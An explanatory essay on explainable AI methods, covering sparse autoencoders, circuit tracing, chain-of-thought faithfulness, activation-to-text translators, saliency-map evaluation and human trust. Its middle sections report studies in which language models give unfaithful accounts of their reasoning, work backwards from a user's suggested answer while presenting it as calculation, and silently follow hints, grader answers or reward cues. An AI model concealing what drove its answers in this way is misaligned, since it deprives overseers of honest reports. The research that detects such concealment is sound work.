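‖a − â‖² + λ·Σⱼ|hⱼ|

The squared distance penalises information lost in the rebuilding. The sum penalises activity, which pushes most features to zero for any one input. A larger λ therefore gives shorter descriptions and a less accurate rebuilding. Each column of V is the direction of one feature.

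This objective does not refer to meaning, so, as *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) points out, somebody has to establish the meaning afterwards. A person or a language model looks at the inputs that activate a feature most strongly and names what they have in common. De Santis and colleagues gave GPT-4.1 ten pictures that strongly activated the feature, with the relevant regions highlighted, and ten that did not activate it, half of them chosen to look similar. They treat the resulting name as a hypothesis. GPT-4.1 gave some features of a skin lesion network names about skin tone, probably because it overinterpreted slight artefacts that the highlighting left in the pictures.

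They then had GPT-4.1 mark each named concept as present or absent in about 1,000 pictures, and trained a bottleneck model on these labels. They limited the model so that, on average, about five concepts made up at least 95% of the contributions to a class score. On 200 species of birds, its accuracy was 73.7%, compared with 76.7% for the original network and 69.1% for the best earlier bottleneck model. On skin lesions, the figures were 72.8%, 79.4% and 64.6%, respectively. The model misdiagnosed one lesion as basal cell carcinoma after detecting "clustered blue-gray ovoid nests". Setting that concept to zero corrected the diagnosis.

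That explanation is more useful than a heat map over the lesion, but it covers only the final step. De Santis and colleagues acknowledge that it does not show how the model decided the nests were present. Random words also still gave far better accuracy than chance. The bottleneck is a new model that sometimes disagrees with the original network, so its reasons may not be the original's.

The choice of concepts also matters. *Concepts from Representations* (2026) also finds candidate concepts with a sparse autoencoder, but uses language models to discard those that describe shortcuts such as the background. This may produce a better classifier, but the filtered list cannot reveal that the original network relied on the background. *AnyBottle* (2026) instead keeps the concepts needed to account for the original model's behaviour, which makes it better suited to explaining that model.

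### Tracing a circuit and switching parts off

Features become more informative when researchers can show how one leads to another. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, did this for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a language model from their company, Anthropic. Their method, described in the companion paper *Circuit Tracing*, uses a relative of the sparse autoencoder. It learns to reproduce what the model's layers of neurons compute, rather than rebuild a layer's activations, using 30 million features that are rarely active. For each prompt, the researchers add correction terms for whatever the features miss. They then draw an attribution graph, whose nodes are active features and whose links show how much each feature contributes to later features and to the output. To simplify the graph, they remove minor nodes and manually group features with related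 meanings.

One prompt asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas. In the graph, "Dallas" features activated "Texas" features, which combined with "capital" features to produce "Austin". The graph describes the substitute model, so Lindsey and colleagues tested it by intervening in the real one. They fixed the labels first, then suppressed one group at a time by setting its features to a negative multiple of their normal value. Suppressing "Dallas" weakened the "Texas" features, and the model named other state capitals. Suppressing "say a capital" made the model complete the sentence with something other than a capital. When they replaced the "Texas" features with "California" features taken from a prompt about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento". *ADAG* (2026) reports that researchers have found a very similar circuit in Llama 3.1 8B, an open model.

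Scores on words would miss a concept that the model uses but the prompt doesn't name, as in one medical example. The prompt described a woman 30 weeks pregnant with high blood pressure, abdominal pain and a headache, and asked which other symptom to check for. The model suggested visual disturbances. Its features for pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy, were active although the word did not appear in the prompt. When the researchers suppressed these features, the model suggested decreased appetite instead. That symptom fits a disorder of the bile system, the other diagnosis represented in the model's activity.

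Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published cases come from those successes, and even in these the graphs capture only a small fraction of what the model does. The method also treats the model's attention as fixed, so it cannot show why the model drew on one earlier word rather than another.

The interventions are good evidence that a group of features affects the answer, but weaker evidence that the group's label is complete. The "Dallas" features also had a direct link to "Austin" that bypassed "Texas". Some interventions worked only at strengths far above the features' normal activity, and some did not work as expected. For example, activating the features for unfamiliar names was not enough to make the model decline a question about the basketball player Michael Jordan.

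### What a model writes about its reasoning

A model's own explanation is much easier to get than an attribution graph, but it can be plausible and still unfaithful, meaning that it doesn't describe how the model computed its answer. Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for 36 + 59, and it answered 95. When asked how it got there, it described the school method of adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens. The attribution graph showed that one pathway estimated the sum to be near 92, another worked out that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 ends in 5, and the two combined to give 95. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the model learned to add and learned to explain addition through separate processes, the latter by imitating explanations in its training data.

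A chain of thought could be more reliable because the model writes it before the answer and can use it to reach the answer. The same researchers found that the written steps sometimes match the model's computation and sometimes don't. When Claude 3.5 Haiku needed the square root of 0.64, the graph showed it computing the square root of 64, as it had written. When it needed the cosine of 23,423, which it cannot compute directly, and the user suggested a final answer, the graph showed it working backwards from the suggestion to find an intermediate value that would lead there. The model's written steps presented this value as the result of a calculation.

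Most tests of chains of thought plant a cue that favours one answer and check whether the reasoning mentions it, without looking inside the model. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) traces this design to Turpin and colleagues, who in 2023 added cues to prompts, such as an answer attributed to an authority or worked examples in which the position of the answer followed a pattern. The cues systematically influenced the models' answers, but the written reasoning did not mention them.

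In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen and colleagues tested models trained to reason at length before answering. They asked multiple-choice questions with and without one of six kinds of hint, then examined the cases where the hint had influenced the answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%. Reasoning that omitted the hint was typically longer than reasoning that mentioned it, so length is not evidence that an explanation is complete. When reinforcement learning led a model to exploit hints more often, it mentioned using them less than 2% of the time.

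Young repeated the experiment with 12 openly available models and 498 questions. Each hint pointed to a wrong answer, and Young counted only the cases in which the model switched to that answer. On average, the reasoning acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of these cases, ranging from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. A model's size hardly predicted its rate, but the kind of hint made a large difference.

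| What the hint told the model | Reasoning acknowledged the hint |
|---|---|
| It had chosen this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor believes this answer | 53.9% |
| Data attached to the question give this as the answer | 69.9% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 77.7% |
| Somebody got this answer from the key without permission | 79.4% |

These rates depend partly on how they are measured. DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 74.8% of the hints in this experiment, almost twice the rate that Chen and colleagues found. Young's suggested explanations are more explicit hints, more lenient judging, and possible changes to the model itself. Classifying the same responses in a different way raised the overall average to 82.6%, and the rate for one model from 68.3% to 98.9%. A rough keyword count found references to the hint in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but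 only 28.6% of the final answers, so a user who sees only the answer would usually not learn of the hint.

Cues can also reach a model from outside the user's question. In *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models*, Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026) gave 15 models evidence of a user's preferences, such as whether the user was liberal or conservative, and then asked for a view on a related matter. The evidence was either a plain summary or raw material such as emails, and it came in the user's message or through a software tool. The researchers measured the share of preference-matching answers whose reasoning stated a decision to tailor the answer to the preference, and did not count reasoning that only mentioned the preference.

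All 15 models disclosed less when the evidence came through a tool than when it came in a user message, even when the wording was identical. This gap ranged from 8 to 77 percentage points, and telling the models that somebody would monitor their reasoning did not reliably close it. All 15 also disclosed less when they had to infer the preference from raw material. The measure probably overstates concealment somewhat. Between 43% and 58% of the answers took the preferred side, depending on the condition, and some presumably would have done so without the cue, leaving nothing to disclose. Gema and colleagues reduce this problem by counting only cases where the model took no firm position without the cue.

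Other researchers are more optimistic about written reasoning, at least for hard tasks. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites studies in which reasoning tended to be faithful when the model needed it to perform well, but also evidence that models often keep writing long after they have settled on an answer. Researchers can tell these cases apart by inserting an error into the reasoning and checking whether it carries through to what follows. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) uses this test and concludes that the causal role of the reasoning depends on how difficult the task is.

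These findings are compatible with the low disclosure rates. A model may be unable to do a long calculation without writing down intermediate results, but it can follow a hint or a prejudice without writing anything about it. Written reasoning is therefore better evidence of how a model solved a hard problem than of whether something improper influenced it. If a model writes that it used the grader's answer, that is worth acting on, but a model that reports no such influence may still have been influenced.

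### Translating activations into words

Some recent methods train a second language model to describe the activations of the first, so the description does not depend on what the first model's output reveals. *Activation Oracles* (2025) lightly retrains a copy of the first model to answer questions about activations inserted into the copy's prompt. According to *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), the training questions all have known answers and cover, for example, hidden instructions that the first model received, or the words just before or after the point where the activations were recorded.

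Researchers can measure an oracle's accuracy on further questions of this kind, but the questions that matter most, such as why a model refused a loan, have no known answers to check against. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) distinguishes a concept's presence in the activations from an oracle's ability to put it into words, and describes oracles with blind spots for particular concepts. An oracle's negative answer is therefore weak evidence that the concept is absent.

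Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, avoid the need for known answers. One language model, the verbalizer, turns an activation h into a text z. Another, the reconstructor, tries to recover the activation from the text alone, giving R(z). Training rewards the pair for making the average of

‖h − R(z)‖²

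as small as possible. The quality measure is the fraction of variance explained, which is 0 if the reconstructor always guesses the average activation and 1 if it recovers every activation perfectly. The trained pairs reached 0.6 to 0.8. Before this training, both models practise on summaries of the preceding text written by Claude, because without this step the verbalizer produces nonsense.

Training rewards a description if the reconstructor can identify the activation from it, even if the description is false or explains nothing. In principle, the two models could develop a private code. To check for one, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their points and translated them into French. The reconstructions became only slightly worse, so most of the information seems to lie in the ordinary meaning of the words. The descriptions also got better during training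 at revealing facts that the researchers already knew, though sometimes only slightly, as on one classification test where accuracy rose from 83% to 86%.

A stronger check is to edit a description and see whether the model's behaviour changes to match. While Claude Opus 4.6 was writing a couplet, the description at the end of the first line suggested it planned to rhyme with "rabbit". The researchers changed the references to rabbits into references to mice, converted both versions back into activations, and added the difference to the model's own activity. When the added difference was strong enough, the model switched to "mouse" or "house", but the intervention worked only about half the time.

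In another test, Opus 4.6 was asked for an odd number after seeing a formula that rewarded even ones. It almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward, but the reward appeared in the descriptions. Changing "reward" to "penalty" there made odd answers more common, which suggests that the descriptions captured information the model was using.

Many claims in the descriptions are still false. For a text about Korean historical records, one description named a chronicle that the text did not mention. The rate of such errors stayed about the same throughout training. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that claims about general themes were more reliable than specific details, and that claims repeated at several neighbouring words were more likely to be true. But they could establish this only for claims about the text, which anyone can check, and not for claims about what the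 model was thinking.

For this reason, the researchers use the descriptions to form hypotheses, which they then test by other means. In one case, Opus 4.6 had to solve an arithmetic problem with a calculation tool. The right answer was 491, but the researchers had rigged the tool to return 492. The model reported 491 and did not mention the discrepancy. The descriptions suggested that it had worked out the answer before calling the tool and had relied on its own result. An attribution graph supported this. Features for "ends in 91" were already active while the model was reading the question, and they influenced the answer more strongly than the tool's output did.

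## How can one tell whether an explanation is true of the network?

Explanations are hard to test because nobody knows the right answer in advance, so researchers test explanation methods indirectly. *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti, 2026) cites a review that found more than 400 measures of explanation quality, and several studies that found many of the common measures unreliable. In the best-known tests, researchers replace the network's weights with random ones, delete the features that an explanation ranks highest, or plant a feature whose importance they already know.

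### Randomising the weights

A network's weights hold what it has learned, so an explanation of what it has learned should change when the weights change. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested this on image classifiers in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. They replaced the learned weights with random numbers, one block of layers after another, starting from the output, and compared each new saliency map with the original. In a second test, they shuffled the labels of the training pictures and trained a network until it had memorised more than 95% of the shuffled labels. This network had learned nothing about what the labels mean, so its maps should differ from those of a network trained on the true labels.

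The plain gradient and Grad-CAM changed substantially in both tests. Guided Backprop, a variant of the gradient that discards negative values on the way back through the network, did not. Its map of a bird looked the same even when every weight was random. With integrated gradients and gradient times input, the signs of the scores became unrelated to the original signs almost as soon as the top layers were random, but the outline of the bird stayed visible. A viewer could easily mistake a map that shows only the size of each score for a sensible explanation.

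The outline survives because both methods multiply by the pixel values, so even a random gradient leaves the picture visible. The gradient alone can also trace edges, even in an untrained network. Adebayo and colleagues show this for a network that applies one filter of 3 by 3 weights across a picture, sets negative results to zero, and adds up the rest. The gradient for a pixel is the sum of the filter weights that link it to active units, which are those with positive results. In an area of even brightness, the pattern of active units is the same around every pixel, so the gradient is the same everywhere. At an edge the pattern changes, and so does the gradient. The resulting map resembles the output of an edge detector, a simple image filter that involves no network.

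A method that fails these tests cannot help with debugging, but passing them proves little. Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, prove that pure noise scores almost perfectly, because two unrelated noise patterns hardly resemble each other. Gradients in these networks look rather like noise, which may partly explain why they did so well.

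Binder and colleagues also argue that a faithful map should stay partly the same when only the upper layers are random, because those layers cannot respond to anything the lower layers ignore, such as the surface of a lake. In one network with connections that carry activity past a layer unchanged, randomising a single layer left the class scores much as they were. When they covered parts of the picture and measured the effect on the output, Guided Backprop did clearly better than the plain gradient and integrated gradients. These are good reasons not to rank methods by the randomisation test. They are a much weaker defence of a map that stays the same when every weight is random, because no learned layers remain for it to reflect.

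### Deleting the top-ranked features

Covering up parts of the picture is one kind of deletion test. The researcher replaces the highest-ranked features with a neutral value, such as the average colour, and measures how far the network's accuracy or score falls. A steep fall is supposed to show that the features mattered. The usual objection is that the network was not trained on pictures with grey patches, so its score might fall because the input is unfamiliar.

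Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, found that this effect can be very large. When they replaced a random 90% of the pixels in photographs from ImageNet, a standard collection, a trained network's accuracy fell from 76.68% to 0.5%. New networks trained on photographs damaged in the same way reached 63.53%. Most of the information needed to recognise the objects was still there, but the original network could not use it.

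The ROAR test, short for "remove and retrain", deletes the top-ranked pixels from both the training and the test pictures, trains new networks from scratch, and measures their accuracy. Its first trial used artificial data with 16 features, only four of which carried information, and a deliberately bad ranking that put those four last. Accuracy fell quickly without retraining, which made the bad ranking look good, but with retraining it held until all 12 useless features had been removed.

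On three collections of photographs, the plain gradient, integrated gradients and Guided Backprop did no better than a random ranking, and usually worse. SmoothGrad did not help either, but two variants of it, which square the scores from the noisy copies before averaging them or take their variance, did far better than chance. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) reports a similar split on a set of small photographs. Grad-CAM did well, but deleting up to 70% of the pixels, starting with those that integrated gradients ranked highest, did not reduce accuracy.

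Although retraining solves one problem, it also means that the test examines a different network. Suppose a form records an applicant's income twice and the original network uses only the first entry. A correct explanation gives that entry the full score. If a researcher deletes it and retrains, the new network will use the second entry, so accuracy will not fall and the correct explanation will fail the test. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge this problem with redundant features and suggest deleting more and more features until accuracy drops sharply.

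Neighbouring pixels in a photograph are often nearly redundant, so ROAR probably favours methods that mark solid areas over methods that mark scattered points. Hooker and colleagues noticed that their two successful variants tended to remove whole objects. In *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation*, smoothing alone made one method's maps perform as well as the best. The poor results for integrated gradients therefore show that the picture remains recognisable after the pixels it ranks highest are deleted, but they are weaker evidence that the original network did not use those pixels.

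### Planting the right answer

Another option is to construct a problem with a known answer. But as Miró-Nicolau and colleagues point out, the answer could be either the features that determine the label or the features that the network uses. These differ whenever a network has learned a shortcut. An explanation should match the features that the network uses, which are harder to know.

One way around this is to specify the model completely. *XAI-Units* (2025) pairs small datasets with models whose behaviour follows from a written formula, so one can work out the correct scores by hand. Another way is to make a shortcut unlikely. *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* (2026) places circles, squares and triangles on crowded scenes from the *Where's Waldo?* picture books. The scene gives no clue to the shape, so a map that highlights the scene is almost certainly wrong. In photographs of real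 birds, a network might well use the background, so a map that highlights it might be right.

Researchers can also measure importance on the trained network itself, if they can remove parts of the input cleanly. FunnyBirds is a dataset of computer-drawn birds with separate beaks, wings and other parts. The software can redraw a bird without its wings, leaving no hole, and the importance of the wings is then

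importance = f(x) − f(x without wings)

Miró-Nicolau and colleagues extended this approach to black-and-white images, tables and time series. They tested nine widely used methods and found significant limitations in all three settings. Their standard is closely tied to the network, but it still depends on a definition of importance. Two parts that matter only in combination each get full credit, whereas Shapley values would give each half. A method can therefore score lower because it defines importance differently.

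Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*, used a translucent watermark as a spurious cue in photographs of cats and dogs. They trained networks to tell the animals apart on three versions of the same photographs. In the first, 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats had the watermark. In the second, half of the dogs and half of the cats had it, so it gave no clue to the animal. In the third, no picture had it. They measured performance with AUROC, where 0.5 means guessing and 1 means perfect separation. The networks trained on the first version scored 0.92 on similar pictures but 0.79 when the watermark no longer indicated the animal, so they had been relying on it.

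Five attribution methods, including integrated gradients and two forms of LRP, highlighted the watermark in all three kinds of network. The presence of a watermark in the test picture explained more than 45% of the variation in how much importance the maps gave that area, while whether the watermark had predicted the animal during training explained at most 3%. The maps again resembled the output of an edge detector.

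Some of that highlighting may have been justified. The networks trained without watermarks did somewhat worse on test pictures that contained them, so the watermark affected their output. Clark and colleagues note that a network trained on the balanced version might also have to detect the watermark to ignore it. But even if every map was faithful in this sense, one could not use the maps to tell a network that used the watermark as a shortcut from one that had learned to ignore it.

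Other tests with planted answers have exposed similar problems. *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance* (Yang, 2019) found that some methods were more likely than others to mark unimportant features as important. *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* (Zhou, Booth and colleagues, 2021) found faults in saliency maps, attention, and rationales (passages of text that a model selects as its reasons). *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) applied SHAP to the features of a sparse autoencoder, using 100 pairs of texts that differed by a small edit. SHAP identified the features affected by inserted text fairly well (AUROC 0.792), but for removed text it was barely better than guessing (0.520). The planted answer was imperfect, since the output moved in the expected direction for only 70% of the insertions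 and 77% of the removals.

There is little reason to trust a method on a hard problem if it fails on an easy planted one. Success is harder to interpret, because a network trained on photographs or loan records may behave very differently from one trained on coloured shapes.

### Why near-identical inputs can get different explanations

Some researchers instead test stability by changing the input slightly and checking whether the explanation stays roughly the same. It often does not, because of the shape of the function the network computes.

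Many networks consist of units that turn negative sums into zero and leave positive sums unchanged. As long as the same units stay active, the network is exactly a weighted sum of its inputs, and its gradient is constant. When a unit switches on or off, the network becomes a different weighted sum. The two sums agree at the border, so the gradient jumps but the output does not. The graph of the function is like a surface of flat tiles that meet at their edges, each with its own slope.

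A network that outputs the larger of two features, max(x₁, x₂), has two tiles, which meet along the line where the features are equal. The table shows the explanations on either side of that line, using (0, 0) as the baseline for methods that need one.

| Input | Output | Gradient | Integrated gradients | Shapley values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1.001, 1) | 1.001 | (1, 0) | (1.001, 0) | (0.501, 0.5) |
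| (1, 1.001) | 1.001 | (0, 1) | (0, 1.001) | (0.5, 0.501) |

The inputs are almost the same and the outputs are identical, yet two of the methods move all the credit from one feature to the other. The Shapley values hardly change because they also account for what each feature would contribute alone. A large network has a great many tiles, some of them very small, so a slight change to an input can cross several borders.

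All the explanations in the table are calculated correctly. The gradient is (1, 0) at one point and (0, 1) at the other, but reading either value as a description of the surrounding area would be a mistake.

An explanation can also change because the network's decision changed, not because the explanation method is unstable. In *Rethinking Robustness*, Kiourti, Singh and colleagues (2025) added faint random noise to a picture and found that the network misclassified about half of the noisy copies, although they looked much like the original. An explanation that stayed the same while the decision changed would be a poor one. The researchers therefore count two inputs as similar only if the network also gives them the same class and nearly the same score for it. Under this measure, the explanation methods ranked in the same order for well-trained and badly trained networks, whereas under an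 older measure the order differed between the two.

More stable explanations may also be less faithful. In the same experiments, SmoothGrad was the second most stable method but had the lowest faithfulness score, while integrated gradients was less stable and scored higher. Kiourti and colleagues measured faithfulness by deletion without retraining, so the comparison is open to the objection about unnatural inputs. The general point doesn't depend on this comparison, though, because an explanation that was the same for every input would be perfectly stable but useless.

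### What an explanation rules out

An explanation must be informative as well as faithful. One that merely repeated the network's output would be entirely true of the network, but would teach nobody anything. Günther and colleagues therefore ask how far an explanation narrows down what the network might do on other inputs.

Their framework starts with a class of functions, F, which represents what the user already knows. For example, F might contain every decision tree with at most five levels, or every differentiable function. The user then sees the network's output for an input x₀. The functions in F that are consistent with this prediction are

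F_predict = { g in F : g(x₀) = f(x₀) }

Next the user receives an explanation, E(f, x₀). The functions consistent with both the prediction and the explanation are

F_explain = { g in F : g(x₀) = f(x₀) and E(g, x₀) = E(f, x₀) }

Günther and colleagues call an explanation non-trivial if it rules something out, that is, if F_explain is smaller than F_predict. This requirement is weak, because an explanation can meet it and still be of no practical use. For example, a decision tree is flat except where it jumps from one value to another, so its gradient is almost always zero, and learning that the gradient is zero at x₀ rules out only trees that jump exactly at x₀.

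They therefore add a stronger requirement. Draw a random sample S of n inputs, and consider every combination of outputs that the functions in each class could produce on S. The explanation is informative if

P( F_explain allows fewer combinations on S than F_predict ) > 0

An explanation is informative if there is some chance of drawing a sample of inputs on which it rules out a pattern of outputs that the prediction alone allowed. A method is informative for a class F if this condition holds for every function in F and almost every x₀, once the sample is large enough. The method is fully uninformative if the condition fails at every sample size.

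A function of one variable shows how this works. Suppose a user knows that f(0) = 0 and, from a gradient explanation, that f′(0) = 1. It is tempting to conclude that f(0.5) is about 0.5. But for any number c, the function

f(x) = x + (4c − 2)x²

has the right value and the right slope at 0, and its value at 0.5 is c. The explanation therefore puts no limit on f(0.5). Now suppose the user also knows that the curvature, the rate at which the slope changes, never exceeds 1 in either direction. Then f(x) must lie between x − x²/2 and x + x²/2, so f(0.5) lies between 0.375 and 0.625. The curvature limit would not achieve this alone, because without the explanation the slope at 0 could be anything.

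A limit on the slope would not be enough. If the slope were always between −2 and 2, the user would know without the explanation that f(0.5) lies between −1 and 1. Learning that the slope is 1 at 0 would not narrow that range, because the slope could change to almost 2 or almost −2 just past 0.

Günther and colleagues prove results of this kind for four types of explanation. One type, the anchor, consists of a rule that the input satisfies, such as "income above 30,000 and no missed payments", and the rule's precision. Precision is the share of all inputs satisfying the rule that get the same decision as the original input.

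| Explanation | Uninformative for | Informative for |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | All differentiable functions; all polynomials | Functions with limited slope and curvature; polynomials with limited degree and coefficients |
| SHAP | Decision trees of any depth | Trees of limited depth |
| Anchor with precision below 100% | Trees of any depth | Trees of limited depth |
| Anchor with precision of 100% | | Trees of any depth |
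| Counterfactual that may not be the closest | Trees of any depth; all continuous functions | Trees of limited depth; functions with limited slope, if the user also learns the counterfactual's score |
| Closest counterfactual | | Trees of any depth; all continuous functions |

The result for SHAP is perhaps the most surprising, because SHAP runs the model on inputs far from x₀. The theorem covers the version of SHAP that fills in absent features without regard to the ones present. These SHAP values depend on the model's overall average and on its outputs for inputs that share at least one exact value with x₀. When features vary continuously, a random sample almost never contains such an input. A deep enough tree can therefore produce any outputs on the sample and still have the required SHAP values. A tree with at most K levels has at most 2ᴷ different outputs, so it cannot match arbitrary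 outputs on a large enough sample.

SHAP is uninformative even for models that add up a separate, arbitrarily deep tree for each feature. Its scores for these models are exact, since each one equals the feature's contribution minus that feature's average contribution. But knowing what an income of 41,250 contributes does not limit what an income of 41,300 contributes, because an arbitrarily deep tree can change its output at any income.

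The closest counterfactual establishes the network's decision throughout a region. If the nearest input with a different decision is 0.2 away from x₀, every input closer than that gets the same decision as x₀. However, search software usually cannot guarantee that it has found the closest one. An ordinary counterfactual establishes the decision only at a single point, unless we also know its score and a limit on how fast the score can change. Suppose the decision depends on whether the score is above or below zero. If the counterfactual scores −0.3 and the score changes by at most 2 per unit of distance, every input less than 0.15 from the counterfactual also gets a negative score.

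Günther and colleagues prove that when a single explanation is uninformative, any finite number of them is uninformative too. For anchors, they prove this only when the rules do not overlap.

These results depend on a strict standard, under which an explanation is informative only if it rules something out with certainty. If an anchor has a precision of 95%, an applicant drawn at random from those who satisfy its rule has a 95% chance of getting the same decision. The anchor is still uninformative by this definition, because any combination of decisions about a finite list of applicants remains possible, however improbable. Günther and colleagues leave conclusions that hold only with high probability to future work. For now, an "uninformative" explanation is one that offers no guarantee, though it may still be useful evidence.

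### Scores that match while behaviour differs

In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) examine a narrower question that many users want answered, which is how the output would change if one feature changed moderately. Their main theorem covers methods with two properties. The scores add up to the difference between the output and the baseline output, and if the model is a sum of separate functions of each feature, each feature's score depends only on its own function. Integrated gradients and SHAP have both properties.

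Two models that each use only one feature, income, show the problem. In the first, the score is half the income. In the second, the score rises from 0 to 2 as income goes from 0 to 1, then falls to 1 as income goes from 1 to 2. Both models output 1 for an applicant with an income of 2. Integrated gradients and SHAP, with an income of 0 as the baseline, must give income a score of 1 in both models, because there is no other feature to share the difference. Yet earning slightly more would help the applicant under the first model and hurt them under the second. The plain gradient does distinguish the models, since it is 0.5 in the first and −1 in the second.

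Bilodeau and colleagues prove that for any behaviour near the input and any score, a sufficiently flexible class of models contains one that has both. Neural networks of reasonable size are flexible enough. The model can behave as required near the input and still get the required score through its behaviour between there and the baseline.

They express the consequence as a limit on statistical tests. Suppose a user looks at the scores and decides whether the model has some property, such as rising with income. Let sensitivity be the chance of detecting the property when it is present, and specificity the chance of correctly reporting that it is absent, each for the least favourable model. Then

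specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

A coin flip achieves a sensitivity and a specificity of 0.5, and always answering "yes" achieves a sensitivity of 1 and a specificity of 0. No test based on these scores can guarantee a better trade-off than such guesses, even if we limit how steep the models can be.

A worst-case theorem does not show how trained networks usually behave, so Bilodeau and colleagues trained networks on five tabular and three image datasets. They used attribution methods to predict whether raising or lowering a feature would increase the output, and whether the output was sensitive to the feature at all, when the feature moved up or down by at most a tenth of its range. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to random guessing in almost every case. The plain gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better on the tabular data, but no method did well on images. The image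 result is less worrying because each feature was a single pixel, and few people need to know what one pixel does.

Their alternative is to change the feature and run the network again. Suppose the output can change by at most as much as the feature does, and the user wants to know whether moving the feature by up to 0.05 can change the output by 0.01. By their formula, five random trials would detect such an effect with a probability of about 92%, and would never flag a feature that has no effect. The number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number of features that change together. They estimate about 20,000 runs for ten pixels of a watermark, which is still feasible for many networks.

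### Debugging and stated bounds

Günther and colleagues accept that explanations can be a helpful heuristic for exploring data or debugging a model, where an occasional wrong lead does little harm. Integrated gradients gave its inventors a good lead in their chemistry network, although both sets of theorems count against drawing firm conclusions from its scores. A developer who sees an odd score can check it by changing the feature and rerunning the network, but someone who receives only a decision and an explanation cannot.

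For such people, Günther and colleagues suggest adding information to the explanation, such as a bound on the model's complexity. The bound has to be tight as well as true. With a curvature limit of 100 instead of 1, the gradient in the earlier example would place f(0.5) between −12 and 13. The explanation would still count as informative, but it would be of little use. The framework establishes whether an explanation carries any information but does not yet measure how much.

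A network made of flat tiles has no limit on its curvature, because its gradient jumps at every border between tiles. However, Günther and colleagues show that a gradient also becomes informative if the user knows it is stable around x₀. For a tiled network, the explanation could report how far the current tile extends from x₀. Within that distance, the network is exactly the weighted sum that its gradient describes, so the user could calculate every output.

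Günther and colleagues prove their theorems for tabular data and leave text and language models to future work. They also see a possible link to image classifiers, where other researchers have observed that gradients usually look like noise in ordinary networks but often make sense to people in networks trained to resist small changes to their input. The theorems would lead one to expect this difference if such training also limits how fast the gradient can change, but nobody has yet worked out the connection in detail.

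## Do explanations help people decide when to trust a network?

An explanation can describe a network faithfully and informatively without showing whether the network's advice is right, which is what a person acting on that advice wants to know. To test whether explanations help people judge advice, researchers give participants a task and an AI system's advice, show explanations to only some of them, and compare the groups' decisions.

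The word "trust" covers several things in these experiments. *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence* (Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues, 2025) defines trust as an attitude, the belief that a system will help someone reach a goal in an uncertain situation, and reliance as a behaviour, the extent to which the system influences what the person does. *Not All Trust is the Same* (Spillner, Ringe and colleagues, 2026) cites Jacovi and colleagues (2021) among those who want trust to be warranted, or calibrated, so that it depends on whether the advice is right. This is similar to the appropriate trust that DARPA aimed for.

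How much people say they trust an AI system is only loosely related to how often they follow its advice. Spillner and colleagues asked 298 people to predict, with an AI system's help, which university students would drop out. The correlation between participants' reported trust in the system and how often they agreed with it was 0.25, so reported trust accounted for only about 6% of the variation in agreement. If users report more trust after seeing explanations, that is weak evidence that they follow the advice more often and no evidence that they follow it when it is correct.

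It is also not obvious when people should rely on a network. Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, imagine two loan applications with identical details. An AI system predicts that neither applicant will default, but one of them does. If reliance is judged by outcomes, a bank officer who followed both predictions was right to do so once and wrong once, although nobody could have told the applications apart. Fok and Weld prefer to ask whether the officer had reason to expect the system to do better than the officer would have done alone. Most experiments still judge reliance by outcomes, which makes more sense over many decisions than for a single one, because good and bad luck tend to cancel out over many decisions.

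### Explanations as a way to check the answer

Fok and Weld argue that an explanation improves a decision only to the extent that it lets the person verify the answer. In their main example, an AI system predicts whether a maze has a way through, and its explanation is a path drawn from the entrance to the exit. Finding a path may take a long search, but anyone can follow a drawn path and see whether it crosses a wall. The person can accept the answers that pass this check and spend time only on the other mazes.

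A little arithmetic shows why this can make the person and the system together better than either alone, which I will call a joint gain. Suppose the system is right in a fraction a of cases and the person, working alone, in a fraction h. If the person recognises every correct answer and solves the remaining cases unaided, the expected share of correct decisions is

a + (1 − a)·h

In Fok and Weld's example, the system is right only 10% of the time and the person 80% of the time. If the person can check the system's advice, their combined accuracy is 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.82, so even very poor advice helps slightly. This calculation assumes that the person is still right 80% of the time on the cases the system gets wrong. Without a way to check the advice, the person can follow it blindly, ignore it, or do the whole task again.

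A list of feature weights does not usually offer such a check. If a system predicts that a defendant will reoffend, and the explanation gives most of the weight to age and past arrests, the judge learns something about how the system works but not whether this defendant will reoffend. The format of the explanation matters less than the task. Fok and Weld compare two systems that both highlight text. One answers where Einstein was born and highlights the sentence in a trusted source that names Ulm, so the reader can confirm the answer. The other wrongly labels a film review as positive and highlights its praise for the special effects. The reviewer goes on to call the film terrible, so a reader who looks only at the highlights will probably accept the wrong label.

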